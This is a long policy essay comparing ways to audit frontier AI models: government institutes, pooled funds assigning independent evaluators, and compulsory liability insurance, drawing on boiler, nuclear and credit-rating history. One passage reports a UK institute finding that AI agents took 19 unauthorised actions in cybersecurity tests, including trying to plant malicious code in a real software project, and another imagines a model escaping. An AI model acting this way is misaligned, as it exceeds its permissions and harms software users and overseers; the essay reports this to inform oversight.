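Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing where "criticality" was high and a few firms dominated the market. They rated each industry's criticality by how badly it could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the evidence was. In aviation, officials helped design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and officials only supervised the auditors.

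Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding who should conduct an audit. A government should first ask how critical the audit is. If criticality is high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If it is low, the government should ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, which will often be private firms when there are many audits to do. Finally, it should choose the type of auditor that fits those answers.

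Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in testing AI models for critical dangers, such as help with biological weapons, when the tests need access to a model's inner workings or to secret information. Private auditors under public supervision could review how a company manages risk, carry out most security audits and run standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

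The comparison shows that government auditing of very dangerous technology is normal, which answers the complaint that it would be an extreme step for AI. It does not show whether government audits are better for the public, because it covers only who audits each industry, not how well they do it. Governments might have taken charge of aviation for historical reasons and done the job badly.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They took the staff numbers of existing regulators and scaled them to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The wide range shows that the method is rough. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 technical staff, which is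 at the bottom of that range.

### What the government institutes can demand

The British institute can test a model before release only if the company consents. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 for such testing. Officials were concerned, but Anthropic released the model without their tests.

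Anthropic had been much more open before. In 2025 it said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its safeguards in response to their findings. The institute had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5. Weeks before the new release, the institute reported that AI agents, mostly running Mythos 5, had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had switched off some safeguards for these tests. It is unclear why Anthropic withheld the next model, and the timing alone does not show that the report was the reason.

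Either country's institute can test a model on general sale, as any customer can. That was of limited use here because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. A public version, Claude Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model but blocks much of the sensitive work the institute would most want to examine.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so the old objection to the Atomic Energy Commission could apply to it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a system for reviewing advanced models before release. The system is also voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to require licences or government approval.

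These institutes are public bodies funded by taxpayers, so a developer cannot cut their budgets. But they lack the powers that make a nuclear inspector hard to refuse, so a developer can decide whether to give them anything to inspect.

### Making government review compulsory

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants government reviews of AI to be mandatory. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that responsible companies would cooperate with a voluntary system but said the government could not count on every developer to do so. He has also argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

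His American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for codes and electronic surveillance. Developers would have to hand over the most powerful models before release, along with details of their training and safety tests. The NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

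Other bills would give the government similar powers. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

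Legal powers are little use without people who understand the models. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match, and government agencies face the same problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House bill would let CAISI pay technical experts more than normal government salaries and give it $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of the NRC's annual budget.

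Long experience has not protected the NRC from staff shortages. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. Relying on fees can also delay hiring. In Power Magazine's *Are NRC Fees Limiting Innovation in the Nuclear Industry?*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports nuclear power, argued that the NRC could not easily recruit and train people before it received the applications whose fees would pay for them. AI regulators would have the same problem whenever a new kind of model appeared. Stein and colleagues recommend combining taxes with industry fees, and the taxes could pay for training in advance.

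Critics also worry about delay. The newsletter amuse argues that an order to stop development could destroy a small company even if the company later won its appeal, because its investors and engineers would leave in the meantime. The largest developers could survive the wait, so slow reviews might protect them from competition. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would spare most small companies, but a newcomer that built such a model would still have to wait.

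Gottheimer's bill limits the delay to 30 days, extendable once by another 30. If the NSA misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a dangerous model could be released unexamined if the NSA has too few experts. The bill requires a fresh review after every substantial modification, so the agency would need enough staff to review updates as well as new models.

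## The case for industry funding with auditors chosen by someone else

An agency with too few experts to test every AI model could still choose a private auditor to test each one, as supporters of assigned auditors propose. Industry would pay, but no company could choose its own auditor or decide whether that auditor gets more work.

In the incentive model, assigning auditors to companies removes the auditors' fear of losing a client, even though the industry still pays them. Dam owners in California already pay for inspectors whom the state chooses, and assignment would extend this arrangement to private experts. Those experts could earn private-sector salaries, and their budget would not have to depend on a yearly legislative vote.

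### From the levy to the auditor

Competitors have shared safety inspectors before. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name that German inspection bodies for cars and medical devices still use. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI developers do something similar before their first disaster.

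Each leading developer would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. A company that spent $19 billion would owe about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. Charitable donors could also contribute. Since a deeper audit costs $1 million or more, even the smaller contribution could pay for several a year. But it would cover little of the cost of evaluators who work inside a company all year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in that kind of work over five years, or $200 million a year on average (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

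A non-profit organisation would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of good red-teaming, and approve the methods they could use. It would then choose an assessor for each company and pay the assessor directly. After a set period, another assessor would have to take over. That rule might have helped at Toddbrook reservoir, whose inspectors had long come from a single firm. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

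The fund would still need a way to choose between qualified auditors. One option is a lottery. The fund, or a regulator, would keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest and draw a name for each company. If the draw is fair, nobody can influence the choice by lobbying. The best-known trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories received randomly chosen auditors paid from a central pool.

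A regulator could also choose the auditors, sending cybersecurity specialists to one developer and biologists to another. It would bill the developers and pay the auditors. This would probably match auditors to developers better than random assignment, but it would give companies an official to lobby, and recent events at the NRC show how quickly political pressure on a regulator can grow.

Anthropic (2026) combined the two methods in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments published in June. The company wants to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for whoever will ask the least of them. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Developers, particularly in high-stakes cases, would then receive a highly rated evaluator at random, so officials would have no say in who examined which company.

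### How English councils get their auditors

In England, a separate body has long chosen the auditors of local councils. Until 2015 this was the Audit Commission, a public body. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 abolished it and let each council either appoint its own auditor, with advice from an independent panel, or join a national scheme that would appoint one for it. Nearly all joined the scheme.

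Public Sector Audit Appointments, a non-profit company that the councils' membership association set up, runs the scheme. It contracts with several accounting firms, assigns one to each council and sets the fee. The councils pay the company, which pays the firms. A council can object to an appointment, but it can't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

The scheme has been much less successful at getting the audits done. Competitive tendering pushed fees down, firms struggled to find staff, and the audits became more demanding. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had signed off only about 1% of councils' accounts for the previous financial year. In December 2024 the government announced that a new public body would take over the appointments.

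None of this suggests that the appointed auditors were lenient, but a council gets no benefit from an independent auditor if nobody audits its accounts. A fund for AI audits would also risk leaving audits undone if it set its fees too low, because the few people able to do the work could earn more by joining a developer.

### The American plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to bond sellers instead of letting the sellers choose them. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bonds made from bundled mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. An agency that refused to give a high rating could lose the business to a rival.

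In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which agency gave each of these complex bonds its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or a rota, and would have considered the accuracy of each agency's earlier ratings. The bank would still have paid, and could have bought a second rating from an agency of its choice, but investors would have seen the assigned one as well.

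The board was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Instead, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the problem for up to two years. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate in the public interest.

In their December 2012 study, SEC staff examined the Senate's plan and several alternatives, including one in which banks would share their data with rating agencies they had not hired, so those agencies could publish their own ratings. The staff recommended a public discussion instead of a rule. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but never created an assignment system.

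Opponents had argued that agencies would compete less on quality if they were assigned work regardless, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. But the SEC never published a finding that assignment would fail. It did not act, which the wording of the law allowed. The episode is therefore weak evidence against assignment. It is better evidence about timing, because support strong enough to win a Senate vote two years after the crash had produced nothing three years later.

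### Who supports pooling for AI

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, fears that AI auditing will repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, so that no developer pays its evaluator directly.

Anthropic has endorsed the idea too, although it pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its first embedded evaluators. When it announced that contract in September 2026, it said in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The company would benefit from a pool, since its rivals would have to contribute and its own audits would be more believable. But it would also give up control over its auditor, which makes its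 endorsement more persuasive than praise for a system that left it in charge.

Anthropic's framework would require developers by law to engage at least one qualified evaluator, but it lists pooled funding as only one of several ways to support evaluators, and random assignment as something agencies "could" do. A government could therefore adopt the compulsory parts and still let each developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

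The same gap appears in a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed on the day of the Accenture announcement. They asked that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on what it finds. A company could satisfy all of these conditions while picking its evaluator and paying a fixed fee, because they do not address V, the value of being hired again.

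Rival AI developers have already pooled money for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and charitable donors set up in late 2023. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the forum, an industry association, could start their larger fund by expanding this one. The existing fund awards grants to researchers who submit competing proposals, however, and developers have not yet had to accept an auditor chosen by someone else.

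### Donations instead of a levy

Charitable money can also break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator, without a new law. METR has gone furthest with this approach. The Audacious Project, which gathers large donations for charities, raised about $38 million for work on dangerous AI capabilities, and about $17 million of it went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. That is more than Koivula and Tlaie's levy would collect in a year from a company spending $100 billion.

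METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, several other foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. It does accept what it calls significant free use of the developers' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire because of a shortage of talent, not funds, so more money would not solve its main problem. Business Standard reports that it had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

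Donations can also stop suddenly. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Redwood survived on its savings. The article could not establish why the money stopped, and one large grant that covers several years can produce the same pattern even if no donor withdraws support. Still, an evaluator with such uneven income would find it hard to promise five years of monitoring.

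### Ties between donors, evaluators and developers

Critics doubt that refusing company money makes METR independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay out of that client's audit. Gyges argued that under the same rules, METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether.

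Critics have also questioned where METR's funders get their money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund organisations that support METR. If so, METR could reduce the wealth behind the grants it receives by publishing a damaging report on Anthropic. Protos had not checked the claim. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funder is Moskovitz, wrote that it had not received the shares.

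METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. But the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled charitable funds without naming their donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and that METR has since sought other donors.

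METR says it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and discloses the rest in its reports. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict. These measures deal well with direct payments but do less about friendships. METR discloses those, but it cannot easily end them while most of the people who understand frontier AI know one another.

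A group funded by a developer's investor can still lower that developer's score. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. It ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Readers can't know whether an unconnected group would have reached the same conclusions until someone without those ties checks the assessment.

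Assigning evaluators by lot would not remove these ties either. If every group on the list shares offices and friends with the developers, any group drawn will too. The body that keeps the list would have to exclude people with close personal ties, which would leave fewer evaluators to draw from.

### Would assigned auditors do good work?

A lottery also removes a reward for good work, because an auditor that develops a better test wins no more clients than one that does not. Scholl raises this problem with Fathom's plan, which relies on private auditors competing to invent better tests. Without random assignment, however, he expects auditors to compete on speed and cost while applying the weakest rules the government allows. He concludes that such a market cannot put safety first.

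The loss may be smaller than it seems, because competition for clients rewards the tests that clients want, and a developer in a hurry may not want a test that finds more faults. The body that assigns the work could create a better incentive by giving more audits to auditors whose work holds up under back-checks. Suppose a fund hands out 40 audits a year, worth $1 million each, to eight auditors. If the four with the best scores get seven audits each and the others get three, each of the top four earns $4 million a year more than each of the others. Developers must have no influence over the scores, or auditors would again profit from pleasing them.

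Scoring auditors fairly would be difficult. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Two auditors who agree about a model may both be wrong. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work, which would at least expose careless methods. Rating agencies would have been easier to score under the Senate's plan, because it becomes clear over time which bonds have failed.

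A random draw may also pick an auditor with the wrong expertise. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that a proper evaluation can require experts in subjects as different as mental health and cybersecurity. The fund could keep a separate list for each type of risk and draw from the right one, but this works only if the lists are long enough. If only two groups can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one has a conflict of interest, the fund has only one candidate. For the rarest skills, a regulator would probably have to choose the auditor openly and explain its choice.

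### Who controls the fund, and who has to pay

Paying auditors from a pooled industry fund protects an auditor from one angry client much better than it protects auditing as a whole from the industry, which may try to control the fund. A single developer would find this hard, since its competitors would have little reason to help it escape a strict audit and might want it to fail. But all developers would benefit from shorter audits, narrower tests and a rule that kept reports secret, so their representatives would vote together on those questions.

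Koivula and Tlaie would have civil society help run the fund, but they do not say how many seats the industry should have. The Senate's plan gave a majority to investors, the people bad ratings had hurt. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a board on which representatives of the public outnumber developers. Setting the levy by a formula, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would also help, because companies could not threaten to cut the budget after a harsh report.

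A formula is of little use if companies can leave the fund. A developer that expected a bad audit would have the strongest reason to withdraw from a voluntary fund, which would then lose the company most in need of examination. The remaining companies might object to paying for scrutiny that a competitor had avoided. The White House accord does not address this problem because it creates no common fund.

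A law could make both the levy and the assigned auditor compulsory. O'Shaughnessy cautions that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a real drawback, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can also do the minimum. Until a legislature acts, the companies could sign a binding contract and pay several years' contributions in advance. A company that left after a bad report would then save no money, but it would still escape the next audit unless the contract also obliged it to accept one.

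## The case for inspection by insurers

Supporters of inspection by insurers want the inspector to pay if a plant it passed later explodes. An auditor picked by lottery has no client to please, but it pays nothing after such an accident. An insurer must pay whether it missed the danger through an honest mistake or lied about it, so it has a reason to be accurate that no fee can provide.

In the incentive model, a false pass hurts an auditor only if someone exposes it, which happens with probability d. But an insurer must pay the claim after an accident even if nobody discovers that its inspector missed something. A lenient insurer could still win customers, but it would lose money on them.

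How carefully an insurer inspects depends on the sum at stake. Let C be the amount it would pay after an accident, and let r be the amount by which inspection lowers the yearly chance of one. Inspecting saves the insurer money when

rC > yearly cost of inspecting

If inspection lowers the annual chance of an accident by one in a thousand, it is worth up to $10,000 a year to an insurer with $10 million at stake. For an insurer with only $100,000 at stake, it is worth up to $100 a year, which would barely cover a visit.

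### Steam boilers in Britain

Victorian boiler owners could choose whether their inspector would also pay for the damage if a boiler exploded. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers for 30 shillings per boiler per year. The historian Peter Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove any excuse for government inspection.

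Fairbairn's association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. Some owners disliked this, and from 1859 new companies offered them inspection and insurance together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

But the insurers did not always inspect. Many owners bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and Bartrip found that insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not visit. Britain recorded about 48 explosions a year in the 1860s, among an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. On a £100 policy, an insurer could expect to lose at most a shilling a year, while a year's inspection at the Manchester price cost at least 30 times as much.

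Insurers also had little power over their clients. Many owners refused to stop production for a full examination, so the insurer had to drop the policy or inspect only the outside of the boiler. If a boiler failed the inspection, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy. Some owners kept running boilers that an insurer had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results.

Deaths from explosions did eventually fall, even though British industry was using far more boilers:

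| Period | Recorded explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 |
| 1850s | 25 | 49 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 |
| 1878–1885 | 41 | 41 |

The early figures are too low because record-keeping was poor. Inspection probably contributed to the later improvement, but it is hard to say how much. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total, and their clients tended to be firms that were already careful. Meanwhile, boiler makers were replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and in the 1870s they adopted machine riveting. A law of 1880 made employers liable for more injuries to their workers. Better medical care may also have saved injured people who would have died in earlier years.

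The insurers and inspection societies helped keep the system voluntary. In the 1880s trade unions backed several bills for compulsory inspection or insurance. All of them failed, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them. Parliament required only an official inquiry after an explosion.

### Hartford and the German associations

The first American boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866. Its founders included members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group, who had debated how to combine insurance with inspection, according to the company's own history (HSB). In the early years, an owner with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year.

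Inspection took up about half of all premiums, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary. Fitch warned that an insurer that cut spending on inspection risked a rise in claims much larger than the savings. By his figures, inspectors found 178,992 defects in boilers in 1915, 22,077 of them dangerous. The spending and the number of defects found are evidence that the company took inspection seriously.

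It is harder to show how many explosions these inspections prevented. Hartford's records for 1880 list 170 American explosions and 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year. We cannot tell from either figure whether insured boilers were safer than uninsured ones of the same age and type.

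Government rules also reduced explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of river steamboats, found that an 1852 federal law had a dramatic initial effect, although steamboat boilers were already getting steadily safer. Federal research into boiler technology may have helped more than the rules. Fitch noted that most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, yet their explosions seemed to fall after federal regulators took control of boiler design and inspection.

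American states later combined the two methods. Massachusetts adopted construction rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and engineers published a national design code in 1915. With government standards in place, states let insurers, which had money at risk, do much of the inspecting. Under a bill in the Maine Legislature, *Legislative Document No. 719*, for example, inspectors who worked for an insurer and held a state certificate would examine every boiler their company covered, at no cost to the state.

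In Germany the boiler owners insured one another. The explosion of a brewery boiler in Mannheim led to the first TÜV. The boiler had too little water and too much pressure, and its owner had maintained it badly, according to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV*. Prussian officials had inspected boilers since 1856, but Mannheim was in the more liberal state of Baden, which had no inspections (Meile der Innovationen). The owners who founded the Mannheim society in January 1866 did not want to wait for the state to act, according to its successor, TÜV SÜD.

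The Mannheim society did so well that the state gave up its own inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. Textile manufacturers in what is now Wuppertal founded a similar association in 1872, which grew into TÜV Rheinland. But the modern TÜV companies sell tests and certificates, so their reputation doesn't show how well inspectors work when they have to pay for accidents. TÜV SÜD certified the Brumadinho dam in Brazil for a fee, and the dam collapsed in 2019.

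### Why Underwriters Laboratories could change who paid

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) also began with insurers and later took fees from the firms it checked. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894, when electric wiring was new and they were paying claims for the fires it caused. They needed honest tests, and UL built its reputation while working for them. The fees manufacturers now pay UL to test their products look like the conflict of interest that critics of client-paid auditing fear.

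Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers that the arrangement still works because the person who buys a heater is usually the person it might burn. Buyers therefore want a mark they can trust, and manufacturers want a test that buyers believe. But a company attacked by someone else's rogue AI model is not the developer's customer, so its wish for better tests has little effect on the developer's sales.

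The distinction is useful but imperfect, because a faulty heater can also burn down the flat next door. Weil's other example fits AI better. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who did not buy the car. They do so because nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so the insurer pays when a driver injures someone else.

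### Weil's proposal for AI

In July 2026 Weil proposed that the law should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance as well. The insurer would take the place of the IVO in Fathom's model. It could hire the same specialists or pay an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The developer would get no legal immunity in return, unlike under Ball's safe harbour.

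Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would set the premium from what it could observe, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and the number of users. It would charge more where it could not tell how dangerous a model was, which would give the developer a reason to open its systems to inspection. A major new training run or a decision to let the public download a model would prompt a fresh assessment. Insurers could make cover conditional on repairs. They would have to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones.

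Weil argues that insurers do not need a long record of accidents to set a price. They covered satellite launches before there was any history of satellite losses, and formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They can charge more when they are unsure, and competition will bring the price down as they learn.

Weil also argues that the government would not need to judge which models were safe. It would only set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. But both tasks still require some knowledge of AI. A minimum of $1 billion is sensible only if someone has estimated how much harm a model could do, and an insurer that covers several developers may be unable to pay if the same fault affects all of them.

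### How America insures nuclear plants

Nuclear power provides a precedent for requiring insurance against very large accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to insure against harm to the public and limits their liability. All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so claims go through this scheme.

Owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, bought from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant caused it. That adds about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Beyond that, Congress must decide whether to pay more, and from what source.

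Collecting all the money in the second layer could take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

The private layer has worked well in its one serious test so far. Insurers were ready to help families by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended a partial evacuation near Three Mile Island in 1979, and they eventually paid about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has reached the second layer.

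A much worse accident could exhaust both. Damage to the public from the Fukushima meltdowns has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculated a liability limit of $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three American reactors. Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners do not pay to insure the worst outcomes. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt company would not guarantee.

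Insurance also did not replace government inspection. A single-reactor site paid an average of about $1.1 million for liability insurance in 2025. The reactor's annual NRC fee is now five times that, and the NRC's resident inspectors work at the plant regardless of the insurers' view of it. Price-Anderson is therefore good evidence that the law can make a dangerous industry share its losses, but it cannot show that insurers would inspect well enough on their own.

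### Why the largest risks barely move the premium

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose it has $1 billion at stake in an AI developer, and the developer's models have a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year, but the insurer would lose only $1 billion in a catastrophe, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year.

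Suppose the models also have a 10% yearly chance of causing $100 million of ordinary damage, such as a hacked company network. That adds $10 million to the expected harm, and the insurer would have to pay all of it. Before overheads and profit, the premium would be about $11 million:

| Risk | Expected harm per year | Part of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | $10 million | $10 million |
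| Catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for about 91% of the expected harm but only 9% of the premium. A $20 million safety programme that halved the risk of catastrophe would save the public an expected $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would therefore have no reason to demand the programme or offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

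Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer discounts to developers that pass independent assessments, but they warn that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global rather than local.

Weil accepts that insurers cannot price the most extreme risks, and wants public oversight of them to continue. He also suggests ways to make developers take these risks more seriously, such as copying the second layer of Price-Anderson by making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. If the six companies in the White House accord each had to pay up to $10 billion, as much as $60 billion more would be available.

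This is the most useful of his suggestions, because it would make each company care about its rivals' safety. But after a nuclear accident, more than 90 other reactors are still earning money that can help pay for the damage, whereas an AI catastrophe might ruin the share prices of all six developers just when they had to pay. If they paid equal shares, as reactor owners do, the careless company would owe no more than the careful ones. A law could make the company at fault pay first, up to everything it owned.

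Weil's public backstop would follow the American terrorism insurance scheme, in which the government shares the cost of extreme losses. It would help victims, but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe unless the government charged developers according to the risk they pose. The government would then have to estimate that risk itself, a task Weil hoped to leave to insurers.

He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened. If a model escaped and did $5 million of damage, and the escape had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, the award would be about $1 billion. This would make a developer pay for extreme risks while it still had the money, which neither of the other suggestions does.

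However, the award would be 200 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. A court would also have to estimate the 1%, and a developer facing such a penalty would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurance cover punitive damages. In those states the developer would have to pay them itself, so its insurer would have no extra reason to inspect.

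Weil's last reply is that precautions against ordinary losses often prevent catastrophes too. Better containment of AI agents, for example, would reduce both hacking claims and the chance of losing control of a powerful model. This is partly right, but testing whether a model can help someone design a virus would prevent very few ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for it.

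### What insurers offer AI companies

An insurer can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by refusing to cover them, and refusing is cheaper. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that in late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, but AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

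In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can file an exclusion without using it, and it is not yet clear how many customers have had their cover cut.

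Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover, but in small amounts. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Some cyber insurers now cover security failures that AI causes, but a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on such a claim (Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). Some AI policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

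Weil thinks the law must require more cover because developers have little reason to buy it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

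Insurers most fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not many connected claims at once. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem. If a law required $10 billion of cover, even a careful developer might be unable to buy it, and the government would have to lower the minimum or stop the company from operating. A law could start by requiring a few hundred million dollars of cover and raise the amount as insurers formed pools, as they did for nuclear power.

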